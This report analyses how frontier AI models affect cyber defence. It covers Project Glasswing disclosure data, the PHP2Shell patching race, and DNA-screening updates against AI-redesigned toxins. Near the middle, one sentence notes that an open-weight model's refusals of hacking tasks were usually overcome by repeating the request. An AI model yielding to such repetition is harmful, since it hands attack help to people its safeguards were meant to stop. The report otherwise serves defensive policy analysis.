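Some of those were false alarms or less serious than the model had rated them. People, mostly at independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of the 6,202. They found that 91% of those they checked were real and 62% were both real and serious. If the rest were similar, the model had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws in open-source software. Anthropic gave no such breakdown for its partners' 10,000.

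Fixing them was much slower. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the developers responsible, who had patched 75 (14%). It had confirmed another 827 but not yet reported them. Schneier found it strange that so few had patches, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing the details.

Anthropic has a reasonable answer to part of this. By convention, people who find a flaw give the developer 90 days to fix it before publishing, and most of that time remained. Publishing unpatched flaws would also help attackers. But Anthropic conceded that the low number also reflected a real problem. Some open-source developers, often volunteers, had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks. If that average covers only flaws already patched, it is too low because it leaves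 out the slow cases.

Anthropic's count of its own successes can't show whether Glasswing made anyone safer. That requires comparing the partners with firms that did not have the model and looking at what attackers did.

### Why Chinese firms are a useful comparison

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) made that comparison using public records. Most disclosed flaws are entered in an international list that records when each flaw became public and whose product it affects. Mosk, an economist at Queen Mary University of London, collected all 176,384 entries from January 2024 to October 2026 and added 720 flaws that appeared only in China's national database.

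Disclosures by Glasswing firms might have risen after the launch anyway, so Mosk used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in another. The 13 Glasswing firms are the eleven named partners, Anthropic, and IBM, which joined in May. The main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, from Huawei and Lenovo to small router makers. No Chinese firm could gain access in the June expansion, whereas most other large companies might have.

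A rough version of the calculation uses average monthly disclosures in the six months before access and the months after it:

| | Before | After | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average Glasswing firm | 29 | 116 | 4.0 times |
| All Chinese firms together | 157 | 193 | 1.2 times |

If the Glasswing firms' disclosures would otherwise have grown at the Chinese rate, access multiplied them by about 3.2. Mosk's estimate on this basis is 3.1. His main estimate is lower, at 2.2, because it measures proportional growth firm by firm. This keeps Microsoft and Google, which had some of the largest increases, from dominating the result. The rise is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002). It remains when any one Glasswing firm is left out, and the same method finds no effect for a pretend launch a year earlier.

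The method works only if both groups' figures would have grown at the same rate without Glasswing. If China had tightened its strict disclosure rules in April, its firms' figures would have fallen and made Glasswing look more effective. Mosk found no sign of that. Chinese disclosures rose, and the share published by organisations outside the Chinese firms' control hardly changed.

A harder problem is that Chinese firms could use none of the leading American models, so the comparison includes the effect of Anthropic's public models as well as Mythos Preview. When Mosk allowed for a separate effect from Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February, the estimate for Mythos Preview fell from 2.2 to about 1.6. This check doesn't separate out the effect of GPT-5.5, which came out two weeks after Glasswing began.

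Mosk also compared the Glasswing firms with 26 large companies outside China, most of which could buy the same public models. By the end of May, the Glasswing firms' disclosures had grown about 40% more than the comparison group's. That figure is probably too low, because the comparison group includes Cloudflare, which found 2,000 bugs with Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic's May update. Early access almost certainly increased disclosures, but "more than doubled" measures the combined effect of Mythos Preview and whatever other American models the Glasswing firms were using.

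Cloudflare also shows how much the public record leaves out. Despite those 2,000 bugs, Mosk's data show no disclosures for Cloudflare in April and May, and about one a month from June to September. A company that finds a flaw in a service it runs can often fix it without telling anyone.

### More flaws, fixed as fast as before

The additional flaws included serious ones. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose to about two and a half times their previous level relative to Chinese firms, and disclosures of flaws that an attacker could exploit remotely without a password roughly doubled. The firms were not simply clearing out old reports, since the typical time between reserving an entry in the list and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22.

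At the average firm, the flaws credited to its own security team rose from about four a month to 32. This is the most direct evidence that the model helped, since those teams had access to it, but their finds account for only about a third of the total rise. Reports from outsiders tripled and account for about two-fifths. For the rest, it is not known who found the flaw. Most outsiders did not have Mythos Preview, so public AI tools may well have contributed.

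Mosk tracked how 7,237 outside researchers responded to the launch. Those who had previously worked only on Glasswing firms' software then reported 57% fewer flaws in it than researchers without that focus, and about two and a half times as many in other companies' products. They were no more likely to stop working. Other software may therefore have benefited from a model its makers couldn't use. The estimate is uncertain because these researchers' reports to Glasswing firms were already drifting down in 2025.

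A large number of new flaws could have overwhelmed the people who write patches. Mosk tested this with reports from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings to software makers and records how long each fix takes. The Glasswing firms did not become slower than other companies, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. The organisations that distribute versions of Linux also passed on fixes for the Glasswing firms' flaws as quickly as before, typically within a day.

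These figures leave out flaws that the firms had found but not yet disclosed, and there seem to have been many. Together, the Glasswing firms disclosed roughly 470 additional flaws a month, but Anthropic counted more than 10,000 serious ones after about a month, across a larger group of partners. Mosk concludes that fixing may be the bottleneck for the undisclosed flaws. The evidence shows that disclosure did not slow repairs, but it can't show that repairs kept up with discovery.

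### Fewer attacks, or just more flaws?

Publishing a flaw also tells attackers about it, so more disclosures could have led to more attacks. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of disclosure. Afterwards, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two-thirds, relative to Chinese firms. The chance that a flaw was a zero-day, meaning that attackers were already using it when it became public, fell by about 70%.

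These results sound like a victory for defenders, but the share would also fall if attackers did exactly what they had done before. Suppose, with round numbers, that the firms used to disclose 1,000 flaws over some period, and attackers exploited 14 of them. The firms then triple their disclosures:

| What happens | Disclosed | Exploited | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the launch | 1,000 | 14 | 1.4% |
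| Attackers use none of the additional flaws | 3,000 | 14 | 0.5% |
| Attackers use none of them, and defenders fix half of the other 14 in time | 3,000 | 7 | 0.2% |
| Attackers use the additional flaws as often as the old ones | 3,000 | 42 | 1.4% |

In the second row, the share falls by 0.9 points although the number of exploited flaws hasn't changed. Mosk measured almost exactly that fall and also attributes it to dilution. The effect is nearly automatic for zero-days, because developers learn about many of them when someone detects an attack, whereas a flaw that a model finds by reading code seldom comes to light that way. Adding thousands of such flaws to the list lowers the proportion of zero-days even if attackers are no worse off.

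The number of exploited flaws is therefore more informative, and it did not clearly change. Attackers exploited about 6.5 of the Glasswing firms' newly disclosed flaws a month within three months of disclosure, both before and after the launch. This counts against the fear, in the last row of the table, that more disclosures would give attackers more flaws to exploit. Mosk's data rule out a doubling of attacks on the firms' products.

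His best estimate is that the number of the Glasswing firms' flaws exploited within three months fell by about a third relative to the 26 large companies outside China, but the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 70% to a rise of nearly 40%. This part of the study covers flaws disclosed up to May 2026, only two months after the launch. The Glasswing firms normally have about four zero-days a month, or eight in that time. Even if defenders had prevented half of them, a drop to four would be weak evidence, because chance alone would produce four or fewer about one time in ten.

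The number of zero-days would have to fall before anyone could conclude that defenders had removed flaws attackers would have used. Mosk expects any fall to come late, because before Glasswing began attackers had already developed most of the zero-days they used in 2026.

Indirect evidence also comes from a public forecasting system that estimates how likely attackers are to exploit each flaw in the next 30 days. It rated the new flaws about as dangerous as the old ones. If the forecasts are right, attackers would eventually have used some of the new flaws. But early forecasts depend largely on the type of flaw, so they measure how dangerous a flaw looks.

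The other finding is that, relative to the 26 large companies, public exploit code for Glasswing firms' flaws rose roughly in line with disclosures, while actual exploitation did not. Researchers often publish such code to demonstrate a flaw. Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and choose the flaws that are most worthwhile to exploit. That would explain why attackers gained so little from the additional disclosures. It would also mean that removing a flaw may not prevent an attack if attackers have others to choose from.

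According to Mosk's summary, AI helped defenders fix more flaws "before attackers exploited them". That is true of the additional flaws, but it would be true even if no attacker would ever have found them. The study gives good evidence that the Glasswing firms fixed more serious flaws without provoking a large wave of attacks, but it is still unknown whether the fixes prevented any attacks.

Mosk calls the fall in the share exploited suggestive. It rests on few cases, since attackers exploited only eight of the Chinese firms' flaws within three months of disclosure in the main period, compared with 59 of the Glasswing firms'. Attacks on Chinese products also take much longer to become known. His data give the date when someone reported each attack, and some of the people who detect attacks work for the Glasswing firms.

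He also lists broader limits. Anthropic chose the firms, so they may differ from others in ways the method can't correct for. The records count only the flaws that companies published, not how many they found or how many remain. They also don't show whether users installed the patches, so the study measures how well companies repair their products but provides little evidence of how safe the computers running them have become.

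### Counting down from April

Any lead that Glasswing gave defenders ends when attackers can use an equally good model. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* reports that Anthropic had expected other companies to need 6 to 18 months to catch up. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released 16 days after Glasswing launched, scored close to Mythos Preview on AISI's hacking tests.

Defenders kept a head start after GPT-5.5 came out, because OpenAI put safeguards on the public version and reserved a less restricted one for approved defenders. Epoch AI, a research group, notes the argument that Mythos Preview can't have been so dangerous, since GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of tests and no catastrophe followed. But the safeguards could also explain the lack of a catastrophe, and GPT-5.5 was well behind Mythos Preview at writing exploits.

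Open-weight models matter more because their developers can't restrict who uses them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, tested two Chinese models and found that they performed like the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The better of the two, GLM-5.2, was four months behind on short tasks and almost seven on simulated networks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in October. The tests were different, so the higher figure doesn't mean the gap widened again.

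If open-weight models also trailed Mythos Preview by four to seven months, an equivalent would have arrived between early August and early November 2026. If a partner reported a flaw on 7 April and gave the developer the usual 90 days, the flaw would have become public by early July, leaving users one to four months to install the patch before attackers could have an equivalent model. For an organisation that joined on 2 June, the 90 days ended on 31 August, possibly after attackers had such a model. Partners who started in March had a few more weeks.

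When open-weight models will catch up depends on which skill attackers need. AISI warned that its figures don't predict how soon these models will repeat the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview made. In July, British and American government testers examined Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed a whole attack on one of AISI's simulated networks once in ten attempts, little more than three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. But in a test with 41 flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, while the best closed models did so for about 20 of the flaws.

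Cheaper models may also help attackers. AISI estimated that a long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model got less far, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the cost of one Claude run. Its safeguards were hardly an obstacle, since it refused tasks only occasionally and repeating the request usually worked.

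A lead of a few months is worth having if defenders use it, so Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* went too far in arguing in June that progress in open-weight models had made the question of who gets access pointless. Defenders did disclose far more flaws. Epoch AI counted about 2,500 disclosures of serious flaws by major organisations in July, five times the monthly record before Mythos Preview. Companies can also repeat the arrangement with each new model, so that selected defenders are always some months ahead. But this works only if defenders fix most of what one model finds before attackers have an equally capable model, and the 14% patched by late May was a slow start.

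### Those without access

Anthropic decided which companies would get the head start, and all the partners it named in April are headquartered in the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, argue that access to the best models is becoming part of a country's defences, and that countries without it are like a small company with old computers and few security staff, facing opponents who may have the latest tools. Mosk similarly compares Anthropic's restrictions to an export control imposed by a private firm.

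Governments can also restrict access overnight. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence for any foreigner to use Anthropic's newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The company couldn't separate foreign users from American ones quickly enough, so it switched both models off for everybody. Two weeks later the department exempted certain trusted partners from the rule for Mythos, and Fable returned to international users on 1 July. Woodward and Rogoyski report that businesses in allied countries lost access without warning, and that the French president said Europe could not build on models that someone might switch off.

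Anthropic replies that its partners' repairs protect many other people too, because a flaw that Microsoft or the Linux Foundation fixes is fixed for customers in every country. Giving the model to everyone would also have helped attackers, because no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. Those without access could use tools based on Anthropic's public models. In the first three weeks, customers using one such tool patched more than 2,100 flaws. They were much faster than the open-source developers, mainly because they were repairing their own code.

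This argument is convincing for a small company that runs only well-known software and installs its updates. Such a company could hardly have used Mythos Preview itself, and it benefits if its suppliers do. The argument is less convincing for a company that has written its own programs or depends on a supplier outside the scheme. Owners of Chinese-made routers get no direct benefit from Glasswing, wherever they live, and attackers already use networks of hijacked routers on a large scale.

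The number of partners was also small compared with the need. Anthropic had admitted about 200 by June, when it wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and developers would probably need the most advanced tools. It wasn't entirely free to expand, because the White House had reportedly urged it in the spring not to widen access. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually run such projects. That body could publish its criteria and hear appeals, which would resolve the complaint about private selection, but a government could still overrule it.

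Woodward and Rogoyski advise countries without their own leading AI companies to negotiate guarantees of access, share computing power with their neighbours, and keep open-weight models in reserve. Only the last option doesn't depend on another country's permission once they have downloaded the model. But attackers can download the same models, so these defenders would get no head start.

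## The PHP flaws of October 2026 and the wait for patches

The public records on Project Glasswing show that large companies repaired more flaws, but not how many of their customers installed the patches. Installation became the main problem in October 2026, when two critical flaws became public in PHP, a free programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites. AI had helped researchers find the flaws, apparently before any criminal did. But most of the servers that reveal their PHP version were running a version too old to get ready-made updates from PHP's developers.

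### An old bug and a new model

Calif, a security firm, found the first flaw in August during an audit of PHP that OpenAI paid for. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Wiz, a security company owned by Google, independently found both flaws some weeks later, using the same model and a Google model.

Anyone who exploited the flaws could take over a web server without a password. Sabin (2026), in *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code*, writes that they had existed for decades, though researchers had traced them only as far back as a version from 2012. PHP's small team of maintainers had known of a bug for two years, according to Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* reports that the bug had stumped human developers,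 and that researchers using AI turned it into working exploits in two weeks. If so, AI contributed partly by showing that a known bug was dangerous. Many open-source projects have a backlog of bugs that look harmless, and some may now be worth re-examining.

The AI's share of the credit is harder to judge. OpenAI presented the discovery as proof that AI can find flaws of this size before criminals do. Calif said that it had used only generally available models and no special tools, and that knowing PHP's history had mattered more than the model. On Calif's account, the AI helped experts who already knew where to look, and attackers with similar knowledge could have done the same. Calif and Wiz found the same flaws within weeks of each other, after more than a decade in which nobody had shown how serious they were, so a third team may have been close to finding them too.

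According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, the response took two months to coordinate. PHP's maintainers led the work on the fixes, while OpenAI, Wiz, the network company Cloudflare and others prepared protections. They tried to keep the flaws secret until the patches were ready, because current models can write exploits quickly once a flaw is known. *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) describes the process as in some ways a model of cooperation, but says it broke down at the crucial moment. News of the flaws got out, and some websites went offline before the patches were available. The PHP project told users on the evening of 20 October to prepare, and released the patches on 21 October.

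A secret like this is hard to keep because everyone who prepares in advance has to know something. If 200 people knew and each had a 0.5% chance of leaking it (invented figures), the secret would have a 37% chance of staying secret. Telling fewer people would make a leak less likely but leave more customers unprotected on the day. OpenAI drew on the PHP case to develop a five-stage plan for handling flaws that AI finds. Zorz (2026) explains in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* that, under the plan, a program's maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first.

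### The race that a patch starts

Before a fix comes out, attackers have to search a whole program for a flaw that may not be there. Afterwards, they can compare the old version with the new one to see what the developers changed. They still need a working exploit and a server that lacks the fix. AI shortens the time this takes, so users have less time to install the fix.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that users install a patch at a steady rate, so that the number of unpatched servers halves every 30 days, every seven days or every day. The table gives the share still unpatched when attackers first have an exploit that works:

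| Time attackers need | Halving every 30 days | Halving every 7 days | Halving every day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 25% | 0.3% | almost none |
| 14 days | 72% | 25% | less than 0.1% |
| 5 days | 89% | 61% | 3% |
| 1 day | 98% | 91% | 50% |

If the number of unpatched servers halves every 30 days and AI cuts the attackers' time from 60 days to five, the share of servers open to attack rises from 25% to 89%. To bring it back to 25%, users would have to install patches 12 times as fast, so that the number of unpatched servers halved every two and a half days.

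Attackers began targeting the PHP flaws before the patches were released. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempt four days before the release. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October and says mass activity began shortly after the release. The early attempts could have come from a leak or from someone who had found the flaws independently, and they don't show that anyone had a working exploit.

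Several security companies were reporting attempts to exploit the flaws less than four hours after PHP published its advisories, according to *PHP2Shell CVE-2026-109618 CVE-2026-109619* (Cran, 2026). There was probably no working exploit online before the fix, although *Fixes issued for critical PHP vulnerabilities* (Kelly, 2026) reported one. PHP's security team found none, and independent researchers could not get the early exploits to work (Cran, 2026). AI had made it easy to write attack tools within hours. The security company watchTowr was seeing a variety of them, but told *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities* (Greig, 2026) that none had yet succeeded.

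### Fifty thousand attempts

Five days after the fix, attempted attacks were still rising. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* gives figures from the Delft Threat Intelligence Lab, which runs decoy servers to attract attackers. By the morning of 26 October, the lab had recorded more than 50,000 attack requests from over 600 addresses in 70 countries. About a tenth of the requests came in a single hour that morning. Most of the addresses had only sent probes, but 171 had begun to send attack code.

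Adel Karimi, a researcher at the AI company Perplexity, recorded 35 successful break-ins on his own decoys. He had set them up to make the attack easier, so the result shows that somebody had a working exploit, but not that it would work on most servers. The security firm Trail of Bits had a better exploit, which it didn't release. Its chief executive said it worked against ordinary configurations under load.

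As of that afternoon, nobody had publicly reported a successful attack on a real organisation. On 23 October, Palo Alto Networks had linked an attack on a European government agency to the flaws, but two days later it said it could not confirm the connection. Amazon's statement that attackers were widely exploiting the flaws, which the press repeated on 22 October, probably referred to attempts rather than successful attacks.

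The difficulty of the attack is a better explanation than patching for why so little happened, because a large number of servers still lacked a fix. Wiz called the necessary steps exceptionally complex, and Adrian Sanabria, a security commentator, wrote on 26 October that the industry had "lucked out" because the flaws were so hard to exploit. Michael Leland of the security company Island told Sabin that defenders had always relied on the gap between "vulnerable" and "exploitable" to gain time, and that this gap was closing fast. It may well be closing, but in October it was still wide enough to matter. An equally common flaw that was easier to exploit would have tested defenders much more.

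Attackers may also have kept quiet. Sanabria points to research suggesting that publicly posted exploits are a poor guide to what criminals have. Some intruders install a way back in and return months later, after the owner has patched the server. One security executive told SC Media UK that he expected new forms of the attack to appear for many months.

On 28 October, *CISA urges federal agencies to patch after PHP exploits observed* (Kelly, 2026) covered another official warning, this time from the US government's cybersecurity agency. Ferreira's headline of 4 November described the exploit as ravaging servers, which went well beyond what researchers had confirmed in October. A month later, *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) asked whether the industry had overreacted, which suggests that the feared wave of break-ins had not arrived.

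### Was it right to go offline?

Much of the visible disruption came from defenders taking services offline. On 22 October, 32 British government services were offline and four were partly unavailable, according to Xinhua's *32 British gov't services offline amid PHP security threat* (2026). The minister responsible, Liz Lloyd, said this was mostly a precaution while staff installed updates. France's interior ministry put all its websites into maintenance, and Finland's state IT provider took public services offline. Some Wikipedia services also went down for a time.

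The Dutch government went further than most, closing its main public websites and DigiD, the system people use to log in to public services. MoveTheNeedle.news' *PHP security flaws force a global reckoning over website shutdowns* (2026) asks whether this was decisive or unnecessary.

The answer depends on what officials could know on 21 October, not on what happened afterwards. Suppose, for illustration, that a breach would cost 200 times as much as a day offline. Closing for a day would then make sense whenever the chance of a breach that day was above 0.5%. Attack tools were circulating and the flaws were rated 9.2 out of 10, so nobody could have ruled out a risk of that size for a server open to the internet. Britain's NCSC told organisations to install the fix, to use temporary protections if they couldn't, and to consider going offline only if those were impossible or too slow.

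The trade-off is different for a service that people need every day. Closing a login system used for tax, healthcare and benefits cuts people off from those services, but leaving it open risks an attacker taking control of it. If AI leads to such alarms every few months, repeated closures will do real harm even when no attack succeeds.

### Versions that nobody updates

Many organisations first had to find out whether they used PHP at all. InfoQ describes operators spending the day on that question, then on where to get the update and how to tell whether it had worked. PHP is built into many products, including firewalls, phone systems and home routers, so a company can depend on it without employing anyone who writes it. Updating a website's publishing software, such as WordPress, does not update the PHP it runs on.

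Even Palo Alto Networks, a security specialist and one of the first partners in Glasswing, had no fix for the software on its own firewalls nearly five hours after PHP's release.

Cran found that 73.5% of the PHP services on the internet that reveal their version number ran version 8.1, which dates from 2021, or an older version. PHP publishes no ready-made update for those versions. A few hours after the release, almost no servers showed a fixed version. News Wire's *PHP2Shell flaw, NCSC urges New Zealand websites to patch now* (2026) reports on a New Zealand scan from the day of the release, in which a third of the sites that revealed a version had no official fix available.

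The true share of unprotected servers is probably below 73.5%. Careful administrators often hide the version number, so the count leaves out many of their servers. Some suppliers repair an old version without changing its number, so their customers' servers look unprotected when they aren't. But if the figure is even roughly right, it changes the simple model above. Even if every owner of a supported version had installed the fix on the first day, nearly three-quarters of the counted servers would still have lacked an official fix.

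Those who did update soon had to consider updating again. *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported a related flaw on 26 October that did not get an emergency patch. Another followed on 23 November, covered in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026). A famous flaw draws researchers to the code around it, and each new flaw they find starts another race to patch systems before attackers exploit it.

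### Trailing-edge organisations

Murphy and Stone's 2025 paper, *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, is about "trailing-edge organisations", which depend on outdated software, have few security staff and struggle to install patches quickly. Murphy and Stone think hopeful accounts of AI in defence describe a small number of well-equipped companies. An AI tool that finds flaws or proves code correct is of little use to a firm that can't install the updates it already has.

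Murphy and Stone expect attacks on small firms to become cheap and attackers to become faster. They argue that copying what the best defenders do today won't be enough for a trailing-edge firm, because attackers will have exploits sooner than they do now. If the firm takes three years to reach today's best practice, that standard may no longer protect anyone by then.

The PHP case supports Murphy and Stone's description of these organisations better than it supports their forecast. Huge numbers of old servers were open to attack, as they would expect, and within hours attackers all over the world were trying to break in. But the cheap, AI-written attacks mostly failed. The forecast requires exploits that work reliably on many different servers, and in October only a few expert teams seem to have had one. That is some comfort for now, but the old servers will still be open to attack when somebody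 less careful than Trail of Bits builds a reliable exploit.

Even a well-run organisation can be on the trailing edge. A hospital may keep an old system because a medical device won't work with a newer one, and a town council may have nobody who remembers how its website was built. For them, an update is a project that needs a budget and competes with other spending.

### A mistake breaks the defender's own service

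If staff are scarce, AI agents could do the patching, but defenders may have to supervise them closely. Dave Chismon of the NCSC argued in September 2026 that defenders can't give AI as much freedom as attackers can, because a mistake may break a service that people rely on.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker's agent fails 99% of the time and a defender's agent succeeds 99% of the time. If each is used on 1,000 servers, the attacker's agent breaks into ten, and the defender's agent knocks ten of the defender's own servers out of action. The attacker is pleased with ten break-ins, but the defender may switch the agent off after ten outages. Defenders therefore need far more reliable AI before they can use it without supervision. Until they have it, a person has to approve each step, which limits how fast they can respond.

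This seems to measure a real disadvantage, and the agents in the 15-minute contest between attackers and defenders had it too, since they often broke a service while repairing it. But the disadvantage is smaller in an emergency. The owners who closed their websites in October accepted a guaranteed outage to avoid a possible break-in, and a 1% risk that an automatic update breaks something is much better than that.

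Chismon's point is stronger for routine patches. By Mosk's figures, attackers exploit only a small share of flaws soon after disclosure, and they are much less likely to use any given flaw against a particular small company. If installing each patch carries a 1% risk of an outage, it is sensible to wait a few days to see whether others have trouble. But the habit of waiting also leaves companies exposed when a dangerous flaw appears.

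Organisations can reduce the risk of mistakes by testing an update on a copy of the system, installing it on a few machines first and keeping a quick way to undo it. Large companies already do this. A trailing-edge organisation may have no copy to test on, so Chismon's problem is worst for those with the fewest people to approve the AI's work.

### Protection that needs no one to install it

For organisations like these, the most useful defences are probably those run by someone else. A hosting company can update PHP for thousands of customers at once and handle the testing. Companies such as Cloudflare, which sit between a website and its visitors, can block known attacks even when the website's server is unpatched. Cloudflare did this for some customers in October, but it also saw attackers change their methods to get past its filters. Blocking therefore gives organisations more time to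 patch but doesn't replace the fix.

Safer programming languages would prevent some of the flaws that now have to be patched in a hurry. Both PHP flaws were errors in how a program handles the computer's memory, which languages such as Rust largely prevent. Rewriting old software in such a language is slow and expensive, though AI could make it much cheaper. The rewritten program would still have to be installed, so it would not protect a server that has run the same software since 2012.

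Basic measures, such as limiting who can reach a system from the internet, can help even with software that old. An old router that outsiders can't reach is much less of a worry than an old public website. In its alert on PHP, the NCSC also advised those who couldn't update or disconnect straight away to look for signs of an intruder before installing the fix, because a patch doesn't remove someone who is already inside.

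OpenAI has committed $1 billion in subsidised access to its cybersecurity programme for defenders with few resources, and in the PHP case its partners also gave technical support. Funding the people who write, test and distribute fixes would help maintainers more, because that work is short of staff.

Some of that money could fund ready-made updates for old versions. PHP published repairs for three of the versions it no longer supports, but only as source code, which users have to build into a working program themselves. Few trailing-edge organisations can do that. Ready-made updates would encourage some owners to put off a proper upgrade, and would leave them with other flaws. For flaws as serious as these two, the updates still seem worthwhile, given how many servers no official update could reach.

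## Whether the defensive argument carries over to biology

The case that defenders gain more than attackers comes mostly from software, where a developer can fix a flaw and send the fix to every user. One biological defence, the software that companies use to screen orders for synthetic DNA, works in much the same way. When researchers found that it missed some sequences that AI had redesigned, most of its makers updated it. Most other biological defences have to protect people's bodies, which can't be fixed by sending out an update.

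### A patch for DNA screening

Laboratories order DNA online and receive it within days. Many suppliers first compare each order with a database of sequences from known toxins and pathogens. Chan and colleagues call DNA synthesis a critical control point because it turns a design on a computer into a physical molecule.

In 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, began to worry that AI could redesign known toxins so that screening software no longer detected them. He, Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and other colleagues tested this and published the results in *Science* in October 2025. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, they worked with two large DNA suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, and with companies that make screening software.

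Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* reports that the team generated about 76,000 designs for 72 harmful proteins. The software flagged nearly all the original proteins but missed many of the redesigned versions. eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* reports that one tool flagged only about 23% of the redesigned versions. After most of the software makers updated their products, average detection was 72%.

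These two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the first is for a single tool and the second is an average. The 72% also includes many designs that probably wouldn't work as toxins. Among those the researchers thought most likely to work, the updated software missed only about 3%. But the team made none of the proteins, so nobody knows how many of the designs would be dangerous.

The researchers borrowed their procedure from computer security. They consulted Microsoft's security staff and told only people who could help or who already knew enough to repeat the work. Microsoft's *Researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat* says the update took ten months and went to DNA suppliers worldwide. Horvitz imagined screening software that would update itself in the background, as Windows does. Microsoft calls the gap a biological "zero day" but admits the comparison is imperfect,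 since the team looked for weaknesses before anyone exploited them.

Wittmann and colleagues left the redesigned sequences out of the paper. IBBIS, an international biosecurity organisation, holds the data and decides who may see it. Applicants must say who they are and why they need it, and the most hazardous material has the strictest conditions. This avoids one of the problems with the PHP patches, which anyone could study to see what had changed. Restricting access can't stop somebody else from making the same discovery, because the AI tools that originally worried Horvitz are free to download.

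The update left a larger problem unsolved. Screening software checks for resemblance to known threats, and AI may eventually design harmful proteins that resemble none of them. An outside expert quoted by the Science Media Centre called predicting such proteins a significant future challenge. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* predicts that list-based checks will fail against AI-generated agents over time, and recommends using AI in the screening itself.

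AI could also reduce false alarms, each of which staff have to investigate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that suppliers receive a million orders a year, ten of them dangerous, and that the software wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Staff would have to examine about 10,000 orders to find the ten. If better software cut the error rate to 0.1%, they would examine only about 1,000, and suppliers could screen more strictly without adding staff.

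### Who has to screen

An update protects nobody if a supplier doesn't screen its orders. On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced its 2024 screening framework, which relied largely on suppliers' own assurances. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security nonprofit, explains the new policy. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen orders with software that NIST, the US standards agency, has verified. They must also check who their customers are, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years.

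Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be barred from new funding for up to five years. One person's violation can count against a whole institution. New benchtop machines will have to block any job that a verified screening system hasn't authorised. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

The policy's main weakness is that it doesn't bind private companies, privately funded laboratories or individuals. Suppliers that serve both these customers and those the policy covers may decide to screen everyone, but NTI points out that a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. A future administration could also revise the policy without asking Congress. Two bipartisan bills could extend screening to the whole market, and major American DNA companies have endorsed legislation that would do so. Neither bill had passed when NTI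 published its analysis on 12 November.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*, quotes three American specialists. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted whether NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of MIT also welcomed the policy and hoped it would lead suppliers to screen all their customers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that it covers new benchtop machines but not the many already in laboratories, and that manufacturers can only encourage owners to trade those in. The existing machines pose much the same problem as the old PHP servers.

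The European Commission's draft Biotech Act, from December 2025, would make sellers of synthetic DNA check orders and customers. It was still under discussion in July 2026, according to The Munich Eye's *EU Faces Scrutiny Over Biotech Competitiveness Measures*. EU governments had agreed a negotiating position in June, but it created no duty to screen. It concerned a separate directive about genetically modified micro-organisms and the processing of organs, according to ΚΥΠΕ's *Το Συμβούλιο ΕΕ υιοθέτησε διαπραγματευτική θέση για Οδηγία Ευρωπαϊκής Πράξης για Βιοτεχνολογία*.

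The United Kingdom's screening guidance, published in October 2024, asks suppliers to check orders and customers. It is voluntary, and no binding British requirement appears to be in force. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, lists Britain, the EU and New Zealand as having initiatives parallel to the American one. Hopkins suggests that American rules could spread screening without a treaty, because foreign suppliers that want American customers would have to comply. That would work best for large exporters and hardly at all for suppliers that sell only domestically.

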